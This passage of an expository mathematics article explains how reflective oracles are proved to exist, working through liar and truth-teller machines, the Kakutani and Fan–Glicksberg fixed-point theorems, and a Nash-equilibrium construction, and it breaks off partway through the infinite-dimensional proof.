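# How Reflective Oracles Are Proved to Exist: Fixed-Point Theorems, Constructive Versions and Machine-Checked Proof

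## Reflective oracles and the fixed-point theorems used to prove they exist

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute alone. The standard example is a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any ordinary program ever stops, but cannot do so in general for programs that consult the halting oracle itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of randomised programs, including programs that consult that same reflective oracle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defined these oracles and used a fixed-point theorem to prove that they exist. The oracle's answers determine how the programs behave, and the programs' behaviour determines which answers are right. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this loop, meaning a table of answers that the loop returns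 unchanged.

Reflective oracles came out of work on truth predicates. Tarski proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way around this result by assigning probabilities to sentences. In *Topological truth predicates*, Fallenstein, posting as Benya_Fallenstein (2014), built a related predicate for modelling ideal reasoners. Christiano replied that the same idea would be easier to follow in terms of programs with an oracle. Christiano had discussed that version with Scott Aaronson and worked it out with Jessica Taylor in the spring of 2013.

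Reflective oracles can be used to model agents that reason about each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each can predict the other, no pair of choices is stable. Agents with a reflective oracle can treat an opponent as an ordinary part of the environment, and Fallenstein and colleagues showed that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Later work applies the oracles to learning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies players who learn one another's strategies, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies an idealised method of prediction that gives simpler hypotheses more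 weight.

### Machines, queries and two conditions

A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine with two extra instructions. It can flip a coin with any rational bias, and it can query an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine and p is a rational number between 0 and 1, and it stands for the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it may choose between the two at random. There are countably many machines and rationals, so all the queries fit in a single infinite list.

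Write O(M, p) for the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and P(M = 1) for the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. Suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such query,

- P(M = 1) > p implies O(M, p) = 1, and
- P(M = 1) < p implies O(M, p) = 0.

If P(M = 1) equals p exactly, neither condition applies, and O(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1. The definition is circular in a way the notation doesn't show, since P(M = 1) depends on O, which M may call while it runs.

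Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, even when a machine repeats a question. The numbers O(M, p) therefore describe the oracle completely, and in the existence proofs an oracle is just this table of numbers. Independence also matters for the oracle's intended use in games. If repeated calls returned one stored answer, the player in Matching Pennies who wants the coins to differ could make the same oracle call as the opponent, learn what the opponent was about to play, and win every round.

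### The liar machine

Let L be the machine that queries the oracle on (L, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Kleene's second recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own source code, so L exists. It always halts after one call.

A deterministic oracle must always give the same answer about L, and either answer is wrong. If it answers 1, then L always outputs 0, so P(L = 1) = 0, which is below 1/2, and the correct answer was 0. If it answers 0, then L always outputs 1, and the correct answer was 1. This is a computational version of the liar paradox. Since a reflective oracle must be right about L, no deterministic oracle can be reflective.

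Now let the oracle randomise, and write x for O(L, 1/2). The machine outputs 1 exactly when the answer is 0, so P(L = 1) = 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, then 1 − x is above 1/2 and the definition requires x = 1, a contradiction. If x is above 1/2, the definition requires x = 0, again a contradiction. If x is 1/2, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition doesn't constrain the answer, so a fair coin is acceptable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, draw the stronger conclusion that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a framework for agents that are part of the world they predict.

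The oracle still gives definite and correct information about L. It must answer 1 to the query (L, 0.49) and 0 to (L, 0.51). It randomises only at 0.5, where L's probability of outputting 1 is neither above nor below the threshold, which is why L cannot make the oracle wrong by outputting the opposite of its answer.

The oracle answers the liar's question with a fair coin only when the threshold is 1/2. If a liar asks about itself at a threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, and the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then the liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and the same argument gives x = 1 − p. The answer probabilities can be irrational even when the thresholds are rational. For example, suppose a machine asks about itself twice at threshold 1/2, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − x², so the only consistent value is x = 1/√2,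 about 0.707. A procedure for producing a reflective oracle therefore has to approximate some of the answer probabilities, because they can't be written as fractions.

### The truth-teller machine

Let T be the machine that queries the oracle on (T, 1/2) and outputs its answer. Let x = O(T, 1/2), the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then P(T = 1) = x. If x > 1/2, the definition requires x = 1, which is consistent because T then always outputs 1. Similarly, if x < 1/2, the definition requires x = 0, which is consistent because T then always outputs 0. If x = 1/2, the probability equals the threshold, so this value is consistent too. The only consistent values are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1.

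Reflective oracles are therefore not unique. Each of the three values is compatible with some set of answers to the other queries. The existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues lets us fix the answers to any chosen queries and still find an oracle that is reflective on all the others. If we fix O(T, 1/2) at 0, 1/2 or 1 and apply the theorem to the remaining queries, the resulting oracle is also correct about T.

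The set of all reflective oracles is also not convex, meaning that it does not always contain the whole line segment between two of its points. For example, one reflective oracle has O(T, 1/2) = 0 and another has O(T, 1/2) = 1. Averaging their tables with weights 3/4 and 1/4 gives O(T, 1/2) = 1/4, which is not a consistent value, so the average is not reflective. This rules out some otherwise attractive ways of choosing a particular oracle, such as averaging all the candidates.

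### Machines that may run for ever

Many machines do not halt with probability 1, and no algorithm can identify them all. If the two conditions are applied unchanged to every machine, no oracle can satisfy them, even a randomized one. Let W be the machine that repeatedly queries the oracle on (W, 1/2) until the answer is 0, and then outputs 1. If x = O(W, 1/2) is less than 1, each call has a positive chance of returning 0, so W halts with probability 1 and outputs 1. The oracle must then always answer 1, which contradicts x < 1. If x = 1, W never halts, so P(W = 1) = 0 and the condition for probabilities below the threshold requires x = 0, which is again a contradiction.

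Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by changing what triggers the answer 0. For machines that may not halt, the conditions are

- P(M = 1) > p implies O(M, p) = 1, and
- P(M = 0) > 1 − p implies O(M, p) = 0.

If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, then P(M = 0) = 1 − P(M = 1) and the conditions reduce to the earlier ones. If M may run for ever, the probability that it does so counts toward neither output, which leaves a gap between the two conditions. For example, suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise loops. The oracle must answer 1 at thresholds below 0.3 and 0 at thresholds above 0.5, but its answer is unconstrained from 0.3 to 0.5. The definition places no constraint on answers about a machine that never halts, so W now has exactly one consistent value, x = 1.

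Leike and colleagues use exactly these conditions, which let the oracle answer freely inside the gap. Wyeth and colleagues, like Kusum, use a stricter notion, the step reflective oracle, whose answers about each machine must switch from 1 to 0 at a single cutoff. According to Taylor, posting as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, an earlier version of the theory from late 2014 required the oracle to answer 0 about any program that could fail to halt with some oracle. Fallenstein soon let the oracle answer freely about such programs instead, which made Solomonoff induction considerably simpler to formalise.

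### From a jump to a set of answers

Finding a reflective oracle can be stated as a fixed-point problem. Given any table of answer probabilities, we can run every machine with that table, note how often each outputs 1, and write a new table with the correct answers. A table that this procedure leaves unchanged is a reflective oracle. The difficulty is that the new table can change discontinuously as the old one varies. For a machine that always halts within a fixed number of steps, P(M = 1) is a polynomial in finitely many answer probabilities, like the 1 − x and 1 − x² above, so it varies continuously. But the correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 when P(M = 1) passes from just below p to just above it.

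For the liar L, this procedure sends x to 1 when x < 1/2 and to 0 when x > 1/2. If a fair coin settles every tie, the procedure sends 1/2 to itself and so has a fixed point, but only because the tie happens to occur at x = 1/2. For the liar with threshold 1/3, a fixed point would have to be at x = 2/3, where the tie rule returns 1/2, so the procedure has none. Choosing a suitable tie value for each query separately would require knowing the solution beforehand.

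The repair is to leave ties open. Replace the single correct answer by the set of all acceptable ones: the set {1} when P(M = 1) > p, the set {0} when P(M = 1) < p, and the whole interval [0, 1] when the two are equal. Such a rule, which assigns to each point a set of points, is a set-valued map, and a fixed point of it is a point that lies in its own set. For the liar L, with x across and the acceptable answers upwards, the picture is this:

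```
  1   ==========+         .
                |       .
                |     .
                |   .
                | .
 1/2            O
              . |
            .   |
          .     |
        .       |
  0   .         +==========
      0        1/2        1
```

The double lines and the vertical bar make up the graph of the set-valued map. The dots mark the diagonal, where the answer equals x. The bar joins the double line above the diagonal to the one below it, so the graph crosses the diagonal once, at the circle. Without the bar, the graph would not meet the diagonal at all. The graph for the truth-teller T runs along the bottom from 0 to 1/2, up the middle and along the top from 1/2 to 1, so it meets the diagonal three times, at 0, 1/2 and 1.

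In the liar's graph, the answer is always 1 to the left of 1/2 and always 0 to the right. For the graph to contain its limit points, the set at 1/2 must include both 0 and 1, and for that set to be convex, it must also include everything between them. These two conditions are the hypotheses of Kakutani's theorem, and the resulting interval [0, 1] is exactly the set of values that the definition of a reflective oracle allows at the threshold.

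The gap for non-halting machines also keeps the limit points in the graph, as the machine W shows. P(W = 1) is 1 for every x below 1 and 0 at x = 1, so here even the output probability is discontinuous. The acceptable set is {1} for x < 1 and [0, 1] at x = 1, so the graph contains its limit point (1, 1), which is the fixed point. Under the conditions that failed for W, the set at x = 1 would be {0}, and the graph would lack that point.

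### Brouwer and Kakutani

Brouwer's theorem, from 1911, concerns single-valued maps. If S is a nonempty, compact and convex subset of n-dimensional Euclidean space and f is a continuous map from S to itself, then f(x) = x for some x in S. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set; in Euclidean space, the compact sets are those that are closed and bounded. In one dimension, the theorem is a form of the intermediate value theorem. The graph of a continuous map f from [0, 1] to itself is on or above the line y = x at x = 0 and on or below it at x = 1, so it must meet the line.

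None of the hypotheses can be dropped. The map x + 1 has no fixed point on the real line, which is convex but not compact, and a quarter turn has none on a circle, which is compact but not convex. The liar with threshold 1/3 and a fair-coin tie rule gives a discontinuous map of [0, 1] with no fixed point.

Thirty years later Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the result to set-valued maps, with von Neumann's theorems on games and mathematical economics in mind. Kakutani worked on a simplex, the n-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, but the result holds on any nonempty, compact and convex subset S of Euclidean space. If φ assigns to each point x of S a nonempty convex subset φ(x) of S, and φ has a closed graph, then some x in S lies in φ(x).

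The map φ has a closed graph if, whenever xₙ converges to x, yₙ lies in φ(xₙ) for every n, and yₙ converges to y, the limit y lies in φ(x). Kakutani called this property upper semicontinuity. Many later authors use that name for a different condition, that whenever φ(x) fits inside an open set, φ(x′) fits inside it too for all x′ close enough to x. The two conditions are equivalent on a compact set for maps whose values are closed sets, so the textbook versions of the theorem agree despite their different wording. Kiruta's encyclopedia article *Kakutani theorem* omits the requirement that S be convex, and the quarter turn of the circle is a counterexample to the statement as printed.

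Two variants of the liar show why the theorem requires both convex values and a closed graph. If the set at x = 1/2 contains only 0 and 1, the graph is closed, but the set is not convex and there is no fixed point. If the set contains only 0, every value is a single point and therefore convex, but the graph is not closed because it lacks the limit point (1/2, 1), and again there is no fixed point.

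Kakutani's theorem is enough when there are finitely many queries, all about machines that always halt within a fixed time and ask only those queries. With n queries, the space is the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, and the map sends each point to a box whose sides are each {0}, {1} or [0, 1]. Every such box is convex, as the theorem requires. The theorem guarantees at least one consistent table, but it doesn't show how many there are or how to find one. The set of fixed points need not be convex, as the truth-teller showed.

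### Infinitely many coordinates

A full reflective oracle is a table with one entry for each of countably infinitely many queries. Each entry is a number in [0, 1], so the table is a point in the Hilbert cube, the set of all such tables. Whether a fixed-point theorem applies to this space depends on how convergence is defined. In the product topology, a sequence of tables converges if each entry converges, even if the entries converge at different rates. Requiring two tables to be close therefore constrains only finitely many entries.

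This weak notion of closeness makes the cube compact. Any sequence of tables has a subsequence along which the entry for query 1 converges, that subsequence has a further subsequence along which the entry for query 2 also converges, and so on. The diagonal sequence, which takes the first table of the first subsequence, the second table of the second, and so on, converges in every entry. This argument is enough for a countable list of queries, though uncountably many would require Tychonoff's theorem on products of compact spaces, which Benya_Fallenstein cites.

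This would fail under a stricter notion of closeness, in which two tables are close only when all their entries are close by the same margin. Let eₙ be the table with a 1 at query n and 0 everywhere else. Any two of these tables differ by 1 at some entry, so the sequence has no convergent subsequence. Under the weaker notion, which compares tables entry by entry, the sequence converges to the table of zeros. However, agreement on the first thousand queries doesn't guarantee agreement on the next one, so an argument about limits can use only finitely many entries at a time. This restriction does no harm for machines that halt within a fixed number of steps, because they can reach only finitely many queries.

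In 1952 Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each published an extension of Kakutani's theorem that covers such spaces. Glicksberg's *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* states the extension for what is now called a locally convex Hausdorff space. This is a vector space with a notion of closeness in which addition and scaling are continuous, distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, and every neighbourhood of zero contains a convex one. Examples include Euclidean space and the space of all real sequences with the product topology, which contains the Hilbert cube. In the sequence space, a basic neighbourhood of zero consists of the sequences whose first k entries have absolute value below some ε, and that set is convex.

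The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem is stated in almost the same way. Let S be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space. Let φ assign to each point of S a nonempty convex subset of S, and suppose that φ has a closed graph. Then φ has a fixed point. In a general space, the definitions of compactness and closed graph must allow for nets, which generalise sequences, as Glicksberg's do. Ordinary sequences are enough for oracles because convergence in the Hilbert cube is given by a metric, such as the sum of 2⁻ⁱ|xᵢ − yᵢ| over all i.

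Glicksberg derives the theorem from the Euclidean one by approximation. Let V be a closed convex neighbourhood of zero. Because S is compact, it contains finitely many points such that every point of S is within V of at least one of them. Their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, is finite-dimensional. For each x in the hull, let ψ(x) be the set of points in the hull that lie within V of φ(x). Each ψ(x) is nonempty because one of the chosen points is always near enough, and convex because V and φ(x) are. The proof needs local convexity so that V can be chosen convex. The map ψ also has a closed graph, so Kakutani's theorem gives a point x that lies within V of φ(x). As V shrinks towards zero, these approximate fixed points accumulate at some point of S by compactness, and that point is an exact fixed point because φ has a closed graph. For the Hilbert cube, one can take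 V to constrain the first k entries to within 1/k and let k grow.

Fallenstein and colleagues cite Fan's paper and apply the infinite-dimensional theorem directly to a product of intervals with coordinates for the queries and for the machines.

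## Finitely many queries: a proof from Nash equilibria

When the list of queries is finite and the machines on it make a limited number of calls, a reflective oracle exists by Nash's theorem, and the proof needs no infinite-dimensional space. By this theorem, every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and the players randomise independently. In an equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions with the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies.

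A reflective oracle resembles such a player. It may answer either way when a machine's output probability equals the threshold, just as a player may mix freely between two actions with equal payoffs. Otherwise, only one answer or action is acceptable. In *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2015) announced a draft paper on this equivalence, which Taylor had first argued for in a forum comment. The finished version is Theorem 5.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues.

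### Closed and bounded sets of queries

Let R be a finite set of queries (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ). R is closed if its machines make only queries that are also in R, whatever answers they receive. It is bounded if, for some number B, no machine in R makes more than B calls in a run, whatever the answers. The set containing only the liar's query (L, 1/2) is closed and bounded, with B = 1. The set containing only (L, 0.49) is not closed, because L makes the query (L, 1/2), but adding that query closes it. The machine W, which repeats its query until the answer is 0, gives a set that is closed but not bounded.

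Write xᵢ for the probability that the oracle answers 1 to query i. If R is closed and bounded, each machine's chance of outputting 1 is a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ. To see this, list every sequence of questions and answers that could occur in a run of Mᵢ. The list is finite, because a run has at most B calls and each call has n possible questions and two possible answers. The probability that a given sequence occurs and the machine then outputs 1 is a product. It has one factor xⱼ for each answer of 1 to query j, one factor 1 − xⱼ for each answer of 0, and a constant that comes from the machine's own coin flips. The factors multiply because the oracle uses fresh randomness at every call. Adding these products and multiplying out the brackets gives

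P(Mᵢ = 1) = Σₖ cₖ · x₁^d(k,1) · … · xₙ^d(k,n),

where no exponent d(k, j) exceeds B. The coefficients cₖ depend on the machine, and some may be negative. If the machines also flip a limited number of coins, the coefficients are rational. A machine that can go on flipping coins indefinitely still has definite real coefficients, though a program may only be able to approximate them.

### Why one player per query is not enough

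The obvious game has one player for each query, and each player's action, 0 or 1, represents the oracle's answer to that query. Player i's payoff is pᵢ for action 0 and, for action 1, the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1 when the players' actions are used as the oracle's answers.

This fails for the liar. If its single player chooses 1, the oracle answers 1, so L outputs 0 and the payoff is 0. Action 0 has a payoff of 1/2, so the player always chooses 0. But an oracle that always answers 0 is wrong about L, which then always outputs 1. The construction fails because the player's choice changes the output probability that the player is supposed to compare with the threshold.

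Repeated queries cause two separate problems. Each player takes one action, so a machine that repeated a query would get the same answer both times. Expected payoffs in a finite game are also linear in each player's mixed strategy, so they cannot contain a power such as x². Having other players supply the answers solves both problems, provided that those players randomise independently and with the right probability.

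### The game

Fallenstein and colleagues use a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with actions 0 and 1. Each of the n queries has one main player, each main player has B copy players, and each copy has its own auxiliary player. The probability sᵢ that main player i chooses 1 will become the oracle's answer probability xᵢ.

Suppose for now that every copy of main player i also chooses 1 with probability sᵢ. Main player i receives pᵢ for action 0. The payoff for action 1 is a sum over the terms of the polynomial for Mᵢ. Term k contributes cₖ if, for every j, the first d(k, j) copies of main player j all choose 1, and 0 otherwise. The copies choose independently, so the expected contribution of term k is cₖ · s₁^d(k,1) · … · sₙ^d(k,n). The expected payoff of action 1 therefore equals P(Mᵢ = 1) for an oracle with answer probabilities s₁, …, sₙ. This holds even if several terms use the same copies,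 because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

In equilibrium, P(Mᵢ = 1) > pᵢ implies sᵢ = 1, because action 1 then has a strictly higher payoff. Likewise, P(Mᵢ = 1) < pᵢ implies sᵢ = 0. These are the two conditions for a reflective oracle, so the main players' strategies give a table that is reflective on R. No machine in R makes queries outside R, so the answers to those queries don't matter, and Fallenstein and colleagues set them all to 0.

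### The matching lemma

The auxiliary players make the copies imitate the main players. Each copy earns 1 if it chooses the same action as its auxiliary, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary earns 1 if it chooses the same action as the main player being copied and the copy chooses a different one, and 0 otherwise. This is a variant of Matching Pennies in which the auxiliary earns 1 from a mismatch only when it agrees with the main player.

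Let s be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and t the probability that the copy does. The matching lemma is that t = s in every equilibrium. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is t(1 − s) from action 0 and s(1 − t) from action 1, so action 0 has an advantage of t − s. The proof has three cases.

- **0 < s < 1.** If the auxiliary always chose 0, the copy would too. Then t would be 0, and the auxiliary would do better with 1. If the auxiliary always chose 1, the copy would too. Then t would be 1, and the auxiliary would do better with 0. The auxiliary must therefore mix, which requires both actions to pay the same, so t = s.
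- **s = 0.** If t were positive, the auxiliary would strictly prefer 0. The copy would then always choose 0, so t would be 0 after all.
- **s = 1.** If t were below 1, the auxiliary would strictly prefer 1. The copy would then always choose 1, so t would be 1 after all.

The lemma completes the proof of Theorem 5.1. Every table that is reflective on R also comes from an equilibrium of this game. In that equilibrium, the copies have the same probabilities as their main players, and each auxiliary flips a fair coin if its copy randomises and otherwise chooses the same action as its copy. The truth-teller's game, for example, has equilibria with s equal to 0, 1/2 and 1, and an algorithm that finds an equilibrium may return any of them.

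*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2008) uses a similar device, a "copy gadget" that also adds one copy and one auxiliary player. It shows that if no player can gain more than ε² by deviating, the copy's probability is within ε of the original's. The same bound holds for the matching game above when ε is below 1/3. If t exceeded s by more than ε, the auxiliary could choose 1 with probability at most ε. The copy could then choose 1 with probability at most ε²/(1 − 2ε), which is less than ε, so t could not exceed s by that much. The argument for t below s is symmetrical.

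### The liar as a three-player game

For the liar, n = 1 and B = 1, so the game has three players. The polynomial is 1 − x. The main player gets 1/2 for action 0, and for action 1 gets 1 if the copy chooses 0 and nothing if the copy chooses 1. The eight possible outcomes are:

| Main | Copy | Auxiliary | Payoffs, in the same order | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1, 0 | main |
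| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | auxiliary |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | copy |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | main |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1, 0 | auxiliary |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0, 1 | copy |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 0, 0 | main or copy |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | main or copy |

In every row, some player gains by switching, so there is no equilibrium without randomisation. Each switch in the first five rows leads to the next row, and the switch in the sixth leads back to the first. Over this cycle, the main player's action goes from 0 to 1 and back, like the answers in the liar paradox.

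With mixed strategies, the matching lemma gives t = s, so action 1 has expected payoff 1 − s. The earlier argument about the liar then gives s = t = 1/2. The copy mixes only if the auxiliary is equally likely to choose either action, so in the only equilibrium all three players choose each action with probability 1/2.

### A machine that asks twice

Let D be the earlier machine that queries the oracle about itself twice at threshold 1/2 and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1, so that P(D = 1) = 1 − x². Since n = 1 and B = 2, there are five players: a main player, two copies and two auxiliaries. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing action 0, and gets 1 for choosing action 1 unless both copies choose 1.

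By the matching lemma, both copies choose 1 with probability s, so action 1 has an expected payoff of 1 − s². The main player must mix, so this payoff must equal 1/2, which gives s = 1/√2, as before. The main player and both copies therefore choose 1 with probability 1/√2, and the auxiliaries flip fair coins. This is the game's only equilibrium, so its probabilities can be irrational even though every payoff is 0, 1/2 or 1.

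Irrational equilibria are known to occur in games with more than two players. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, note that every two-player game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. They also give a three-player game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities, one of which is (√13 − 3)/2, about 0.303. For every n ≥ 4, they construct an n-player game with payoffs from the same three values whose only equilibrium has probabilities that no formula using arithmetic and roots can express.

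### The shorter route through Kakutani's theorem

Kakutani's theorem gives the same result without a game. Let φ be the map described earlier, which sends each table x in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ to the box of acceptable answers. These boxes are nonempty and convex, so we only need to check that φ has a closed graph.

Suppose that tables x⁽ᵏ⁾ converge to x, that y⁽ᵏ⁾ lies in φ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) for every k, and that y⁽ᵏ⁾ converges to y. If P(Mᵢ = 1) > pᵢ under x, the same holds under x⁽ᵏ⁾ for all large k, because polynomials are continuous. The i-th entry of y⁽ᵏ⁾ is then 1 for all large k, so the i-th entry of y is 1. If P(Mᵢ = 1) < pᵢ, the same argument shows that the i-th entry of y is 0, and if P(Mᵢ = 1) = pᵢ, there is nothing to check. So y lies in φ(x), as Kakutani's theorem requires. The theorem therefore gives a table x that lies in φ(x), and this table is reflective on R.

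This proof is shorter, and it needs no copies because a polynomial may contain powers of x. Ten queries with up to ten calls each need only a ten-dimensional cube, whereas the game would have 210 players. Fallenstein and colleagues nevertheless call the game proof more elementary. In 1951 Nash published a proof of his theorem that relies only on Brouwer's theorem, so the game proof can avoid set-valued maps. Someone who already has Nash's theorem, for instance formalized in the proof assistant Lean, needs only the polynomial and the matching lemma.

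Fallenstein and colleagues point out that any algorithm for Nash equilibria, applied to this game, gives a constructive way to find the oracle. The algorithm needs the payoffs as input, so this works most directly when the machines flip a limited number of coins and the coefficients are rational. Daskalakis and colleagues note that computing equilibria is hard in general, even for two players, so the algorithm may be slow.

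### Unbounded machines and infinitely many queries

If a machine has no limit on its calls, its output probability need not be a polynomial, but it can still be continuous. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin before each call and stops at the first tails. It makes more than k calls with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, so polynomials approximate its output probability to within any desired error, uniformly over all tables. The output probability is therefore continuous, and the Kakutani argument on the cube still works. However, the game would need infinitely many copies, which Nash's theorem does not allow.

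The proof would fail for W even with infinitely many copies. With the threshold at 1/2, action 0 would give the main player a payoff of 1/2, and action 1 would give a payoff of 1 unless every copy chose 1, in which case it would give 0. The matching lemma still applies to each copy separately. If s < 1, the probability that all the copies choose 1 is 0, so action 1 has a payoff of 1 and s must be 1. If s = 1, every copy chooses 1, so action 1 has a payoff of 0 and s must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the game has no equilibrium. In the Kakutani proof, the corresponding failure is that W's graph lacks a limit point. The weaker conditions for machines that may not halt restore that point.

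Infinitely many queries require infinitely many main players, even if each machine makes only one call. Peleg extended Nash's theorem to infinitely many players in 1969. Rachmilevitch (2013), in *Symmetry, equilibria, and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players*, states that an equilibrium exists for any number of players if each has finitely many actions and all payoffs are continuous in a suitable sense. Limiting the number of calls each machine makes is enough for continuity, even if the machine uses coin flips to pick its query from an infinite list, because queries far down the list have little total probability. Peleg's theorem can then replace Nash's in the proof.

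Peleg also showed that an equilibrium may not exist without continuity. In his counterexample, each player chooses 0 or 1, and choosing 1 instead of 0 raises a player's payoff by 1 if only finitely many players choose 1 but lowers it by 1 otherwise. Changing finitely many choices cannot affect whether the number of 1s is finite, so by Kolmogorov's zero-one law the probability that it is finite is either 0 or 1. If the probability is 1, every player should choose 1, which makes the probability 0. If the probability is 0, every player should choose 0, which makes the probability 1.

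Rachmilevitch constructs another game without an equilibrium, in which only one player has a discontinuous payoff. For every ε > 0, that game has an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. The game for W also has approximate equilibria. If the main player and all the copies choose 1 with probability 1 − δ, and the auxiliaries flip fair coins, then only the main player can gain by deviating, and the gain is δ/2.

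In *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026), Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe proved that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if probabilities need only be finitely additive. Finite additivity requires the probabilities of finitely many disjoint events to add up, but not those of infinitely many. With such probabilities, the approximate equilibria of W's game have a limit in which each copy chooses 1 with probability 1, although the probability that they all do is 0. Such an equilibrium doesn't describe how W runs, because the probabilities of a machine's run are countably additive. So if the oracle answers 1 with probability 1 every time, W almost surely never stops.

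### From reflective oracles back to Nash equilibria

The converse is Theorem 4.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues. Suppose a game has n players, two actions each and rational payoffs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each player i, a machine Eᵢ simulates the game twice, once with player i choosing 1 and once choosing 0, and calls the oracle to get the other players' actions. If player i's payoffs are u for action 1 and v for action 0, Eᵢ outputs 1 with probability (u − v + 1)/2. On average, P(Eᵢ = 1) is 1/2 plus half the expected advantage of action 1.

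Player i's program asks the oracle about (Eᵢ, 1/2) and plays the answer. A reflective oracle must answer 1 if action 1 has the higher expected payoff and 0 if action 0 does, and it may answer either way if the payoffs are equal. These are exactly the conditions for a best response. The probabilities O(E₁, 1/2), …, O(Eₙ, 1/2) therefore form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on these n queries. A player with more than two actions can compare them one at a time, keeping the better action at each step.

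In Matching Pennies, let the first player win when the actions match, and let s₁ and s₂ be the players' probabilities of choosing 1. The formula gives P(E₁ = 1) = s₂ and P(E₂ = 1) = 1 − s₁. This is a two-machine version of the liar, and the only consistent values are s₁ = s₂ = 1/2. If both players instead win when their actions match, as when two drivers choose a side of the road, then P(E₁ = 1) = s₂ and P(E₂ = 1) = s₁. This is a two-machine version of the truth-teller. Under some reflective oracles both drivers choose 0, under some both choose 1, and under some each flips a fair coin.

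Every equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle. To obtain the oracle, we fix the answers to (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2) at the equilibrium probabilities and apply the existence theorem to all the other queries. Theorem 4.1 then shows that the fixed answers are correct too. This argument depends on being able to fix some answers in the existence proof, an option that Wyeth and colleagues leave out of their version because they do not need it.

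By Theorem 4.1, the results of Orzech and Rinard also apply to oracles. Their four-player game has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle must answer the four corresponding queries with that equilibrium's probabilities. No formula using arithmetic and roots can express these probabilities.

The queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2) form a finite closed set, and each Eᵢ makes at most 2(n − 1) calls, so Theorem 5.1 applies to them. Any proof of Theorem 5.1 that does not use Nash's theorem would therefore also prove that every two-action game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium.

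## All queries at once: the 2015 proof on an infinite product space

For finitely many queries about machines that make a limited number of calls, the Kakutani argument compares each threshold with P(M = 1), which is a continuous function of the oracle's answer probabilities. For machines in general, P(M = 1) can jump when an answer probability changes slightly. Appendix B of the 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues avoids the jump by assigning each machine M a number, eval(M), and comparing the threshold with that instead. The proof requires eval(M) to agree with the values of the states that M can reach in one step. This is weaker than requiring eval(M) to equal P(M = 1), but the two are still equal whenever M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1.

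### Points of the space

The proof counts the contents of a machine's tapes and its current position in the program as part of the machine, so one step of computation turns a machine M into another machine N. There are still only countably many machines, because a tape holds finitely many symbols at any moment.

A point of the space is a pair of functions (query, eval). The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p). The number eval(M) stands for the probability that M outputs 1, except that it may also include some of the probability that M runs for ever. Both numbers lie in [0, 1]. Writing 𝓜 for the set of machines and ℚ for the rationals, the space is

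A = [0, 1]^(𝓜 × (ℚ ∩ [0, 1])) × [0, 1]^𝓜.

Both exponents are countable sets, so A is a copy of the Hilbert cube. For machines with more than two possible outputs, Wyeth and colleagues replace the single number eval(M) with a probability distribution over the outputs.

At most points of A, the numbers are unrelated to the machines' behavior. The proof defines a set-valued map f that sends each point (query, eval) to the set of points (query′, eval′) that satisfy certain conditions relative to (query, eval). A fixed point of f satisfies those conditions relative to itself.

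### The conditions on query′ and eval′

Suppose first that the oracle has to be right about every query. The conditions on query′ are the familiar ones, with eval(M) in place of the output probability:

- if eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1;
- if eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0;
- if eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number in [0, 1].

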